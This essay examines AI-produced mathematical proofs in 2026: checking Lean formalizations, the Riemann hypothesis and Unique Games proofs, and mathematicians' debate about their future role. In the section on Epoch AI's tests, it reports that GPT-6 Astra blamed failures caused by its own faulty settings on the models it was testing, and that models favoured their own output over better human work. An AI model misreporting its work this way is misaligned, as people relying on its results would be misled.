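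Lean cannot detect that a theorem has been proved before, because a second proof is equally valid. Nor can it establish that a result is a record. Anthropic announced that its model Claude had raised a bound concerning the zeros of the zeta function from 41.6% to 67.2%. Lean can confirm the new figure, but someone has to check other people's papers to know whether 41.6% was the previous best. The company had two of its own mathematicians study the work and asked two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, to examine it.

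Judging how original a proof is takes longer. The theorem on the zero-free strip is new, but much of the credit for its methods belongs to earlier authors. Dunn told Quanta that the proof is "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", and it relies in part on techniques that he and Radziwiłł pioneered. Leech and colleagues mention one new tool, a sieve, which counts numbers such as primes by filtering out the rest. They also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called the theorem a strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without the Riemann hypothesis itself.

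Even counting distinct proofs requires judgment. Adamczewski and Bloom's experiments produced six AI disproofs of Erdős problem 74. After a first look, they thought these contained three distinct arguments, but they call deciding the number subtle and subjective. They add that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged existing work.

### Whether AI can audit the statements

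AI systems could do much of this checking too. Bastounis and colleagues showed ChatGPT one step of the Navier–Stokes manuscript and asked it to look for mistranslations. In less than four minutes, it found the discrepancy between four and five derivatives and gave the relevant lines of code. Few people could search that code so quickly, but the test does not show how many mismatches ChatGPT would find unprompted, because the researchers had told it which step to examine and that they suspected a problem.

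An AI auditor could also translate a Lean statement back into English without seeing the original, test it on small numbers, and look for an example that meets all its assumptions. It could search old papers for other versions of the problem. A very short solution to a problem open for decades would be a good reason to search harder, as it was with problem 124.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical texts is harder than the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given computer program will eventually stop. No algorithm solves the halting problem for all programs, so the theorem rules out a method of resolving ambiguities that never fails. It does not rule out a method that is usually right. Programmers can easily see that many particular programs stop, and an auditor of the October release needs to deal with a few hundred particular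 statements.

An auditor may share a misunderstanding with the system that wrote the statement, especially if both are the same model. Using models from different companies would reduce this risk, but those models are trained on much the same literature, including its mistakes. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) list specification and regress (if a second AI checks the first, what checks the second?) among the basic faults of automated proof. They conclude that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only after people have read, criticized and absorbed it.

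This goes too far for the proof itself, since several independently written kernels give better grounds for belief than a tired referee. It is more convincing for the statement, because a computer can compare two formal statements exactly but has no formal version of what Erdős meant by "density" to compare them with. Mathematicians have to settle what he meant among themselves, and sometimes the best answer is to keep several versions and number them separately.

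This leaves people with less to read than it may seem. Software can compare files and list axioms, and AI can search for traps and earlier papers. If that work were done well, a specialist might need an hour to read the main statement of each of the 372 families and confirm that it is the question the field cares about. The total would be 372 hours, a little over nine 40-hour weeks. Mathematicians agreed long ago on the meaning of the zeta function, and Mathlib records it. When a statement depends on a new definition, they will agree only after using the definition and finding out whether it does what they wanted.

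## Understanding and explaining proofs that AI found

A theorem can be correctly stated and proved without anyone knowing why it is true. In November 2026, days after a mathematician working with AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him in an overview of the proof and its reception. How much this matters depends on what people want from mathematics.

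### Thurston and Bessis on the purpose of theorems

The American topologist William Thurston thought that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that theorems are a means to it. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston (1994) compares mathematicians to people who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find they have no use for the list. He also recalls how Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a massive computer calculation to prove the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any flat map. In his view, the controversy that followed arose because mathematicians still wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof.

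Thurston's main evidence comes from his own career. Early on, he quickly proved several major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, but his papers assumed background that few readers had. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out". He thought plenty of good questions remained, and that people stayed away because the papers were too hard to learn from and there was too little credit left for anyone else. In his next subject, three-dimensional spaces, he mailed notes on his way of thinking to about 1,200 people and was slow to publish some of his proofs, and the field flourished. This is weak evidence because the two fields may differ in many other ways, but the October release resembles the foliation papers more than the notes.

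People often quote Thurston's essay without its context, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out. Thurston was defending himself, because Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had cited his work as an example in a paper against speculative mathematics. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn replied that he had steered the discussion away from the reliability of published research. In 1994 mathematicians had to divide their working hours between writing complete proofs and explaining ideas. Lean now provides the reliability, often with little human work, so their objection has less force against a formalized AI proof, although such a proof may lack an explanation of its ideas.

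David Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, makes a related argument about credit in *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026). He complains that the profession gives its best jobs to people who prove hard theorems and gives nothing for definitions. One of his own best theorems took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express. He never submitted that paper to a journal, but he then used one of its definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, which made his reputation. An AI system that proves theorems would take over the work that earns credit and could leave the more valuable work undone.

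Bessis chose an example in which the definitions left almost nothing to prove, but a proof may still be very hard when the objects in a problem are well defined. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, and mathematicians agreed on its meaning throughout the 167 years in which they failed to prove it.

### What it takes to understand a proof

The sum of the first *n* odd numbers is *n*². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. One proof is by induction. The claim holds for *n* = 1, and adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, turns *n*² into (*n* + 1)². This proof is complete, and Lean would accept it. Another proof starts with one square tile and adds L-shaped layers of 3, 5, 7 and more tiles around two of its sides, making a larger square each time.

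Someone who has seen the layers can do three things:

- *Say why the theorem is true.* Each odd number is exactly the size of the next layer.
- *Reuse the method.* Layers around three sides of a cube contain 7, 19 and 37 small cubes, so 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 should equal 4³, and it does.
- *Say where it fails.* Without the first tile, every total is one short of a square, as in 3 + 5 + 7 = 15.

A person can check every line of the first proof without gaining any of these abilities. Thurston lists several ways to think of a derivative, including the slope of a curve, a speed and the best straight-line approximation. He warns that the differences between them fade once people translate them into precise definitions. A Lean file records a proof's logic but does not necessarily preserve the mental picture that would help a reader.

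In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his July lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) proposes that authors should publish a result only if they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He regards a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even when a computer has verified it. The organisers of STOC, a computer science conference, now ask for a video in which an author explains the work.

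### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and its extension to Dirichlet *L*-functions. He released four pages of remarks and a Lean archive of about 17 million lines, but no ordinary paper. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks the archive is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it, and that he intended to understand it and write it up properly.

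The theorem itself is certain. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he compiled all 175,187 files at the University of Waterloo and found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two independently written kernels accepted the proof. Mathematicians can therefore use any result that earlier papers proved by assuming the hypothesis. Thurston recognised that people sometimes want a result only so that they can quote it, and they can do that without understanding the proof.

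Experts can also explain the outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an interactive atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, describes one hard estimate and two steps that turn it into the theorem. The estimate concerns sums like

*G*(*y*) = Σ Λ(*n*)(*y*/*n* − 1) − *y* log *y* + (1 + γ)*y*,

where *n* runs over the whole numbers up to *y*. Λ(*n*) is log *p* if *n* is a power of a prime *p*, and 0 otherwise, so the sum is a weighted count of primes and their powers. The remaining terms, in which γ is about 0.577, subtract the smooth trend. What is left is a combination of waves, one for each zero of the zeta function, and a zero with real part β produces a wave whose height grows like *y* to the power β.

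If the Riemann hypothesis holds, every wave grows like the square root of *y*, and apart from a small constant *G*(*y*) stays within about 0.046 times that root. At *y* = 1,000,000 this is 46 in either direction. A single zero with real part 0.6 would eventually break any limit of this kind. The proof excludes such zeros as follows:

1. It combines sums of this type and shows that the combination stays below *x* to the power ½ + 9ε at every point *x* of certain stretches of numbers, where ε can be as small as one likes. Each stretch runs from some *Y* to *Y* to the power 3/2, for example from 10,000 to a million, and there are such stretches as far out as one likes.
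2. A zero with a real part above ½ would produce a wave that rises through this ceiling. An upper limit is enough, because a wave that falls must also rise. No such zero can exist.
3. The zeros lie symmetrically about the line with real part ½. Since there are none to its right, there are none to its left, and all of them lie on the line.

The ceiling is the difficult part, and Alpöge traces it to an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who worked in a simpler setting with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov counted solutions with an auxiliary polynomial that has a repeated root at each of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counted with repetition, so if each root repeats ten times, at most ten of them are different. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated root, so Alpöge and Claude imitated the repetition with a chain of theta lifts, operations that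 turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using about √*X* links for primes up to *X*, or 1,000 for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

By early December, specialists had written much more about how the ceiling leads to the theorem than about why the ceiling holds. Rubinstein had AI systems write a guide to the proof for the zeta function, which reached 265 pages by 22 November. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, but reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Holtz (2026) gives a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* and states that it does not derive the remaining arithmetic bound. McBurnett also lists a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola and Claude that specifies the steps it takes on trust. A careful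 reader of these texts can follow the overall plan and see which steps require relying on Lean.

The proof is also getting shorter. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems, in a readable edition of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of 76,000. The readable edition is shorter than the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. Most of the original 17 million lines, then, had nothing to do with the difficulty of the theorem. Alpöge had predicted such simplifications. McBurnett reports that Alpöge thinks real difficulty means mathematicians still lack the right concepts. This supports Bessis after all, if the concepts that make the proof easy turn out to differ from those used to state the problem.

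Within ten days, before people could explain the method, the company Axiom had extended it to zeta functions of whole families of number fields, assuming that three published theorems hold. If an AI system can adapt an argument that people can't yet explain, reusing a method no longer proves that somebody understands it.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof must by definition be intelligible and give people insight. Under this definition, the Riemann hypothesis would be unproved today and would become proved once people understood its proof, even with no new evidence for it. It would also be hard to say how many people must understand a proof before it counts. It is clearer to say that the theorem has a proof whose central part mathematicians don't yet understand.

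A text by a human author can be just as hard to assess. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo released a 940-page proof of his own, written without AI. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found that 293 statements were false as printed and that the whole argument depended on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Readers learned from the formalization where the proof fails, which is part of understanding it.

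### The Unique Games Conjecture and the October release

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows how long it takes a specialist to understand one of the October results. The conjecture, by Subhash Khot, concerns equations such as *a* − *b* = 2 in clock arithmetic. On a clock with five hours, *a* − *b* = 2 and *b* − *c* = 1 imply *a* − *c* = 3, so *a* − *c* = 4 cannot also hold. If all the equations can hold together, a solution is easy to find, because choosing one value determines the others. Khot conjectured that if only 99% of them can hold together, finding values that satisfy even 1% is NP-hard on a large enough clock, which means at least as hard as thousands of problems for which nobody expects a fast method.

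Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. In his October blog post *The Mathocalypse*, her husband Scott Aaronson reported her comment that the proof invents a completely new construction. She then spent several weeks doing little but studying the proof with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and other colleagues, and with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Aaronson (2026) reproduces the abstract of her resulting lecture in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*. In the abstract, Moshkovitz writes that OpenAI's text, like the others released that day, is not especially readable for human mathematicians, and she offers a "mental map" instead.

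Moshkovitz's map centres on a code, a way of writing an answer with so much repetition that checking a few positions reveals cheating. Earlier attempts stalled using either the Hadamard code, which writes a three-bit answer as 8 bits, or the Long Code, which needs 256. The AI model found a new code based on trees, which Moshkovitz describes as "Hadamard with a noise test". She also picks out ingredients that could be useful elsewhere, such as a quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one. Her lecture on 4 November drew nearly 200 people in the room and online. In the three-hour recording, she explains where the older codes fail and how the new one avoids their limitations, but doesn't reach the soundness analysis, which shows that a system built from an unsolvable problem has no good assignment. Other experts are writing fuller versions.

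Moshkovitz can explain why the construction works, which parts others can reuse and where the older methods fail. Reaching this understanding took a leading specialist and several colleagues about four weeks, even with help from AI and a Lean proof confirming that the argument was correct. Number theorists were faster to relate the zero-free strip to known ideas. Frank Calegari and Alexander Dunn were publicly assessing it within two weeks of the release, but its methods were partly familiar to them.

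People rushed to explain the Riemann hypothesis, but most of the 372 result families are less famous and may wait much longer for a reader. Bessis once announced a theorem on a slide, hoping that a younger mathematician would write out the proof, and later realised that his claim had removed the incentive to do so. OpenAI has now claimed hundreds of results in this way. Tao reports that the website for Erdős's problems already had dozens of AI-generated proofs by August, and that in a substantial number of cases no expert had come forward to vouch for them.

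Specialists have also worked through AI results from outside the October release. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites two papers that followed Claude's August theorem on the share of zeta zeros known to lie on the critical line. Lamzouri gave a new proof in September that the share exceeds two thirds, and in October Knausgård raised the bound from 67.2% to 67.35%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis made these bounds obsolete a month later, but Lamzouri's proof is still useful for understanding the method.

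Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol posted the first paper on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes construction nine days after the announcement, according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). They used AI to decipher OpenAI's manuscript, compared the resulting statements with the Lean version, and stated that they did not claim to have verified the construction themselves. The essay also reports the mathematician Scott Armstrong's view that people will still understand such proofs, but some weeks after they appear.

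The startup Physical Superintelligence gave experts time to study its proof before announcing the result. In early November it published the proof, found with an internal Claude model, of a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The conjecture concerns polynomials in yes-or-no variables and implies a limit on how much faster quantum computers can be at certain tasks. The company had told Aaronson about the result several weeks earlier. By the time he wrote about it, experts had gone through the proof, and four computer scientists from MIT and Stanford had written an exposition that he called "beautiful-looking", though he had not yet understood the proof himself.

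### A spanning tree paper with human authors

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song did the explaining before they published. Their paper of 23 November 2026 is about finding minimum spanning trees, such as the cheapest set of cables that connects a group of towns, given the cost of each possible cable between two towns. Computer scientists wanted a method whose running time grows in proportion to the number of possible cables. A 1995 method achieves this on average, but it relies on random choices. The best method without randomness, from 2000, took longer by a factor that grows with the network, but so slowly that it never exceeds 4 in practice. The new paper removes this factor.

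Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) quotes the authors' statement that AI had "entirely generated" the main ideas. They credit the model GPT-6.2 Astra and describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. A factor of at most 4 makes little difference to anyone laying cables, so the result is valuable mainly for what it teaches about algorithms. To simplify the proof, the authors had to know which parts were essential. The three of them can therefore answer readers' questions about the theorem, although they didn't come up with its main ideas.

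### Whether AI can take over the explaining

AI systems can write explanations too, and mathematicians may soon have no reason to write their own. The evidence on quality is mixed and quickly goes out of date. Tao wrote in August that AI texts have nearly flawless grammar but often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new idea. Alpöge's experience in November fits this. Claude also wrote out the Riemann proof as a "book", whose first theorem began by noting that a number different from ½ is either larger or smaller than ½. Alpöge said the book was over 250,000 pages long, but later called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

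Results are better when the task is shorter. Tao cites a controlled test called First Proof, in which experts graded four AI systems' solutions to ten unpublished research problems for both correctness and exposition. For seven of the problems, at least one solution needed only minor revisions, if any. The models tested date from May 2026 or earlier, so current ones should do better. For *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, Casey Dunn (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 build an interactive website for a general audience. It introduces the zeta function clearly, starting from a sum that a reader could do by hand. Explaining a well-known problem is easier than explaining a new proof, because the model can draw on many good explanations written by people.

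Tao also warns that an explanation can be too polished. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. A text that makes every step look equally easy lacks these signs. But a model could learn to mark the difficult steps, and readers can ask it about any line they don't follow, which they can't do with a paper. Exposition may well stop being a service that only people can provide.

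A person can produce an explanation without understanding it. No understanding was lost when Tao used AI to turn his lecture slides into the essay, since he had already worked out the argument and could have defended all of it in front of an audience. Alpöge could not have done the same for parts of his timeline of the Riemann proof. He warned that where Claude was the expert, he was paraphrasing a summary that "might make zero sense".

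Better AI explanations would therefore save people time, though people would still have to do the learning themselves. Thurston estimated that specialists can usually grasp a new proof in their own subfield from an hour's talk. At that rate, someone whose subfield includes ten of the October families could learn the main ideas from ten hours of good talks, whether a person or a model prepared them. Moshkovitz and her colleagues spent weeks on a single family.

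*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* quotes Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who welcomes AI's ability to find useful mathematical truths whether or not people can understand them. This is reasonable for someone who only needs to quote a theorem, but most mathematicians seem to want to understand the proofs too. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about the proof, ten days after independent checks had confirmed it.

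## Whether research still needs mathematicians

Mallat defended mathematicians mainly as people who teach and think clearly. Whether research still needs them is a separate question, and people who have discussed it since October often mean different things by it. For example, a researcher can believe that many good problems remain and still doubt that a 22-year-old should start a doctorate.

### Avenues that have closed

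Hugo Duminil-Copin won a Fields Medal in 2022 for his work on phase transitions, such as a magnet losing its magnetism when heated. According to Japan Today, he told colleagues at the French Mathematical Society, "All the avenues of research I had are now gone". He was talking about his own plans, and he may expect other avenues to open, since he added that "we're facing a new day".

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of short statements from the first days after the release, the group theorist Xiaolei Wu describes finding almost all the field's major open problems on OpenAI's list. One of them was whether Thompson's group F, a well-known infinite group, is amenable, which roughly means that one can take fair averages over it. The model proved that F is not amenable. Wu had tried this problem many times with ChatGPT and had expected such a day to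 arrive about a year later.

Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, made a rough count of the famous problems solved each year, using Wikipedia's page of unsolved problems and help from Claude. From 2015 to 2025 the count averaged about three a year, none solved with AI. For 2026 it had reached 13 by 30 November, all with AI. Three of the 13 were not yet on Wikipedia's list, and one is a candidate theory of quantum gravity rather than a solved mathematical problem.

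The count also implies that people working without AI solved no famous problem in 2026. At the old rate, eleven months without a solution would happen by chance only about 6% of the time. But mathematicians who would once have worked without AI now use it, so the lack of solutions does not show that they can no longer solve such problems on their own.

François Charles, who heads the mathematics department at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris and also has a role in AGMAI, told AFP that he was "not at all pessimistic" about mathematics. He said AI may remove some obstacles, and scientists should respond by being more ambitious. He is right that the questions will not run out. Now that five colours are known to be too few for the plane, for instance, mathematicians can ask whether it needs six or seven.

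However, an endless supply of questions gives people work only if AI doesn't do all of it. If a model can also answer the more ambitious questions, pursuing them only delays the loss that Duminil-Copin described. Charles's optimism is therefore justified only if people working with AI get further than AI alone.

The evidence for that premise is mixed. Pagel compares an AI system to a research team that proposes a strategy, divides the problem into smaller claims and tries to prove each one, while a human mathematician "frames the question and steers". Levent Alpöge worked with Claude in this way on the Riemann hypothesis. But Pagel also says that some AI agents already supervise others and abandon dead ends, which is a form of steering. Most of the October results came from a single prompt, with no human steering afterwards.

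### Where the next mathematicians would come from

Charles does worry about careers. He told AFP that AI is changing how people enter the profession, including at doctoral level. A doctoral student usually works on an unsolved problem that an adviser thinks is within reach. The work teaches the student the field, and the solution shows future employers that the student can do research. When a model can solve many such problems in hours, a solution is much weaker evidence of the student's ability.

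Henry Bradford, in the Proofs and Prompts collection, worries most that bright young people will no longer have a reason to spend the years it takes to become good enough to contribute to mathematics. He still hopes AI will enrich people's understanding, but he thinks the community first has to agree on a realistic path for young mathematicians.

Another contributor, Henry Wilton, is far angrier. If OpenAI wanted to destroy the mathematical community, he writes, "this would be a great way to go about it". He sees open problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or even centuries, and that gives them long-term goals and a way to measure progress. In his view, OpenAI used up a large part of that resource in a day.

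Mathematicians also use up open problems by solving them, as they are meant to, but slowly enough for others to adjust. A mathematician who spends five years on a problem also trains students and gives talks during that time, so more people are able to pose the next problem once this one is solved. A model that solves it from a single prompt produces a manuscript but doesn't train anyone in the process.

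Others have gone further than Wilton. In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, Kasirzadeh (2026) quotes Kirwin Hampshire, a doctoral student who wrote in July of a "profound spiritual crisis" and feared that doing mathematics would become a quaint craft. She also quotes Logan Graves, who thinks the era of human mathematicians is ending or already over, and that mathematicians should stop being researchers and live first like priests and then like monks.

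*Maths et IA* (Gastineau, 2026), in the French magazine Revue21, describes a profession split over how to respond, with some star mathematicians and young graduates openly opposing both AI and the colleagues who cooperate with the companies. The article opens with an imagined scene in June 2035, in which one of the last mathematicians at Brown University works in a small "AI group" that deciphers obscure texts written by AI. He has just learned that the Riemann hypothesis has been settled, which in reality happened ten days before the article appeared.

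### Villani on the path and the conclusion

News reports give very different impressions of Cédric Villani, who won a Fields Medal in 2010. AFP called him "a strong critic of AI". A few days earlier, *Cédric Villani salue l’IA* (Vernet, 2026) had presented him as welcoming a mathematical revolution unprecedented in four centuries. On 1 November, *IA : les mathématiciens ont été « naïfs » regrette aujourd’hui Cedric Villani* (Dufeigneux, 2026) reported that he warned of the "replacement" of mathematicians and admitted that scientists had been somewhat naive.

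These reports conflict less than their headlines suggest. A person can call a change the largest in four centuries without being glad of it, and most of Vernet's article is the journalist's own commentary. Villani also hasn't always opposed AI. He wrote a report on it for the French president in 2018, and in July 2026 he was still discussing how to define "AI" in Regards' *L'IA rend fou*. He most likely takes AI's abilities very seriously and has grown more worried about their effects.

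He made his argument about research in an interview with the newspaper Le Figaro, which AFP quoted. Inspired by the television detective Columbo, he said that in mathematics "the conclusion is less important than the path to get there". Most episodes of *Columbo* show the murderer at the start, and viewers keep watching to see how the detective works it out.

The Riemann hypothesis is a good example. Pagel points out that computers had already confirmed it for the first 12 trillion relevant cases and that almost nobody thought it was false. She expects the first proof to be valuable mainly for new links between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows where in its 17 million lines those links are.

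Other results fit less well. In July, Alpöge disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a statement in algebra. The conclusion itself was important because most mathematicians had believed the conjecture was true. The same goes for many of the 78 counterexamples in the October release.

Even where Villani is right about the path, a proof is a path, and AI can find proofs too. His remark is a good reason for people to study proofs, and it agrees with Thurston's view that mathematicians produce understanding, but it gives no reason to think that people have to discover the proofs.

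### Posing questions and connecting fields

Gabriel Peyré, an applied mathematician, readily admits that AI can find proofs he would have missed. Peyré (2026), in *Le Jour où… « L’IA a fait des maths mieux que moi »*, thinks it matters little whether people or machines are better at mathematics. He finds the pleasure of the work in noticing, often while talking with a colleague, that one idea might explain two problems that seemed far apart. The colleagues then work out what the problems share and gradually build a concept others can use. He thinks AI could still improve considerably at asking the right questions and sensing which connections deserve attention.

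Roman Sauer, another contributor to the Proofs and Prompts collection, has found that AI can already make some of these connections. A favourite trick of his is to replace a manifold, a curved space of any number of dimensions, with a different kind of object divided into layers. The trick comes from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. He used it in a paper on curvature with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert extended their work.

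OpenAI's model used the trick and drew on both papers to solve problems 207 and 335 of the release, which Sauer says "could not be farther apart". Both uses were unexpected, even though the trick's inventor knew it better than anyone, and Sauer was stunned. He concluded that mathematicians should "radically expand" their idea of what a mathematician does. Retreating to whatever they currently regard as human qualities, he argued, would leave them with an ever smaller role. His answer is hopeful, but he doesn't say what the expanded role would include.

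Peyré could reply that the model looked for a connection because somebody had given it two problems to solve. He is describing an earlier stage, when two people notice a resemblance before they know what it is useful for. That may be a real difference, but it is much narrower than the claim that people connect fields and AI doesn't.

Peyré's example from applied mathematics is stronger. He studies how cells develop. When biologists bring him experimental data, it is often hard to find a mathematical question whose answer would teach them anything about the cells. He has to discuss with them what they measured and which assumptions are reasonable, and he would find it very hard to hand this stage over to AI.

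He also notes that only one of OpenAI's more than 700 manuscripts is related to his research. This is weak evidence about what AI can do, because the release consists of answers to precise questions. A biologist's half-formed question about cells would never have been on a list of open problems, so the release does not show how well the model would handle it.

### Who chose the 4,000 problems

Nicholas Williams, also writing in the Proofs and Prompts collection, points out that besides solving problems from the literature, mathematicians have to work out "what the good conjectures should be in the first place". Until the summer, AI seemed to depend heavily on people for conjectures. Quanta Magazine reported in August that AI's greatest successes in mathematics had been answers to questions posed by Paul Erdős.

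Wilton complained that OpenAI had shared neither its method of selecting problems nor its failure rates. The company has disclosed that it gave the model about 4,000 problems, which partly answers the complaint about failure rates because it implies that more than nine in ten attempts produced no result. OpenAI has apparently not disclosed who chose the problems or how. Mathematicians may have drawn up the list, or a program may have collected questions from published papers.

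In either case, people almost certainly posed most of the questions, but they may not have selected them. AI can already attempt the selection. A company could easily use an AI-made ranking of open problems, like the one Leech and colleagues used, to decide what its model should try next.

Long before language models, computer programs were also generating questions that mathematicians took up. In the 1980s the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote a program called Graffiti, which compared measurements of networks across a stock of examples. If one measurement was never larger than another in these examples, the program printed the inequality as a conjecture, unless it followed from something already known.

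One of Graffiti's conjectures can be explained with towns joined by roads. Each pair of towns has a shortest route, made up of some number of roads. The conjecture was that the average of this number over all pairs is never larger than the number of towns in the largest group with no direct road between any two. For five towns in a row, the average is 2, and the first, third and fifth towns form a group of 3. Fan Chung proved the conjecture for all connected networks in 1988.

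In 2021, DeepMind researchers and mathematicians trained a neural network to predict an algebraic property of a knot from its geometry. The network succeeded surprisingly often, which suggested a previously unknown link between the two. The researchers then identified the geometric measurements its predictions depended on, and András Juhász and Marc Lackenby used this to formulate a conjecture. Their first version was false, but they proved a corrected one. People had chosen the subject and the measurements to compare, and the network's predictions helped them find the relationship.

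So AI can suggest questions worth a mathematician's time, but it is less clear whether any question posed by the models of 2026 has started a new line of research. None of the mathematicians quoted here gives an example. The nearest case in Pagel's essay is the theory of quantum gravity that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted on 25 November after months of close work with GPT-6 Astra. A person led that work, and the theory is too recent for other physicists to have adopted it.

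AI may lead to new theories indirectly, because mathematicians often invent a concept to solve one problem and then study it for its own sake. Around 1830, Évariste Galois used groups to determine which polynomial equations can be solved by a formula. The study of groups later became its own field, in which Wu works. If computer scientists start studying what else the tree-based code from the Unique Games proof can do, an AI system will have started a new field without anyone asking it to.

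Good questions are harder to identify than to produce in large numbers, where producing them is easy. Part of a question's importance is logical, and AI could estimate it. The Riemann hypothesis mattered partly because hundreds of theorems depended on it, and a program can count those. Another part depends on what people care about. Wilton writes of open problems, "The value they have is the value we have given them". A model could learn to predict this part from what mathematicians cite and discuss, but that would still require mathematicians whose interests it could predict.

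### Epoch AI's tests of research judgment

Peyré's view that AI is weaker at judgment comes from experience. The research organisation Epoch AI has measured something similar by giving AI models the work of its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, from October. Six models received 11 tasks in five areas:

- designing graphics
- writing short research reports
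- building interactive data tools
- researching AI data centres
- designing research projects

Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees, so a score of 100% would mean a model could take over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The models did well at coding and data analysis and worse at tasks that called for judgment.

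The low scores reflect mistakes such as one GPT-6 Astra made in a small trial experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, although they came from a fault in its own experiment.

Epoch published a second round on 17 November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

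If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in less than a month. Hong and colleagues had also dropped one task, making simple charts, from the first round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. The tests therefore show that the weakness is shrinking quickly.

A third Epoch test, described by Owen and Bye (2026) in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, comes closer to discovery. Agents had to invent a new method for training AI models, and their results were compared with those of a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper about that method. They used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the best achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. This early result is based on one method, so it is weak evidence of how agents would do on others.

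These tests are of limited relevance to mathematics. None of the tasks involved proving a theorem or proposing a conjecture, and a single attempt without help is unlike Alpöge's long work with Claude. The invention test would also have been a poor predictor of the October release, which came out the same week with several new mathematical methods.

The difference may lie in how easily a model's errors show up. An agent that tries a bad idea in a proof will usually get stuck, and Lean will reject a step that doesn't follow, but an agent that designs a bad experiment still gets a number and may accept it. Choosing a conjecture is more like designing an experiment, because no program can check whether a conjecture is interesting. The Epoch results therefore give some support to Peyré's claim about questions, even though they come from another field, but they also suggest that the claim may not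 hold for long.

### What further progress would change

If a future AI system could pose questions and sense connections as well as the best mathematicians, and could explain its results clearly, some of the arguments for human researchers would fail at once, while others would hardly change.

| Argument | Who makes it | If AI had these abilities |
|---|---|---|
| A person has to frame the question and steer. | Pagel | It would fail. For steering, it already fails in most of the October results. |
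| People are better at asking questions and sensing connections. | Peyré | It would fail. |
| Scientists can take on more ambitious problems. | Charles | People could still set the goals, but AI might not need them to reach the goals. |
| The path matters more than the conclusion. | Villani | It would remain a reason to study proofs. |
| Young people need a way into the profession. | Charles, Bradford | It would hold only if society still wanted human experts. |
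| Progress in mathematics depends on human purposes. | Kasirzadeh | It would hold, because it is about what counts as progress. |

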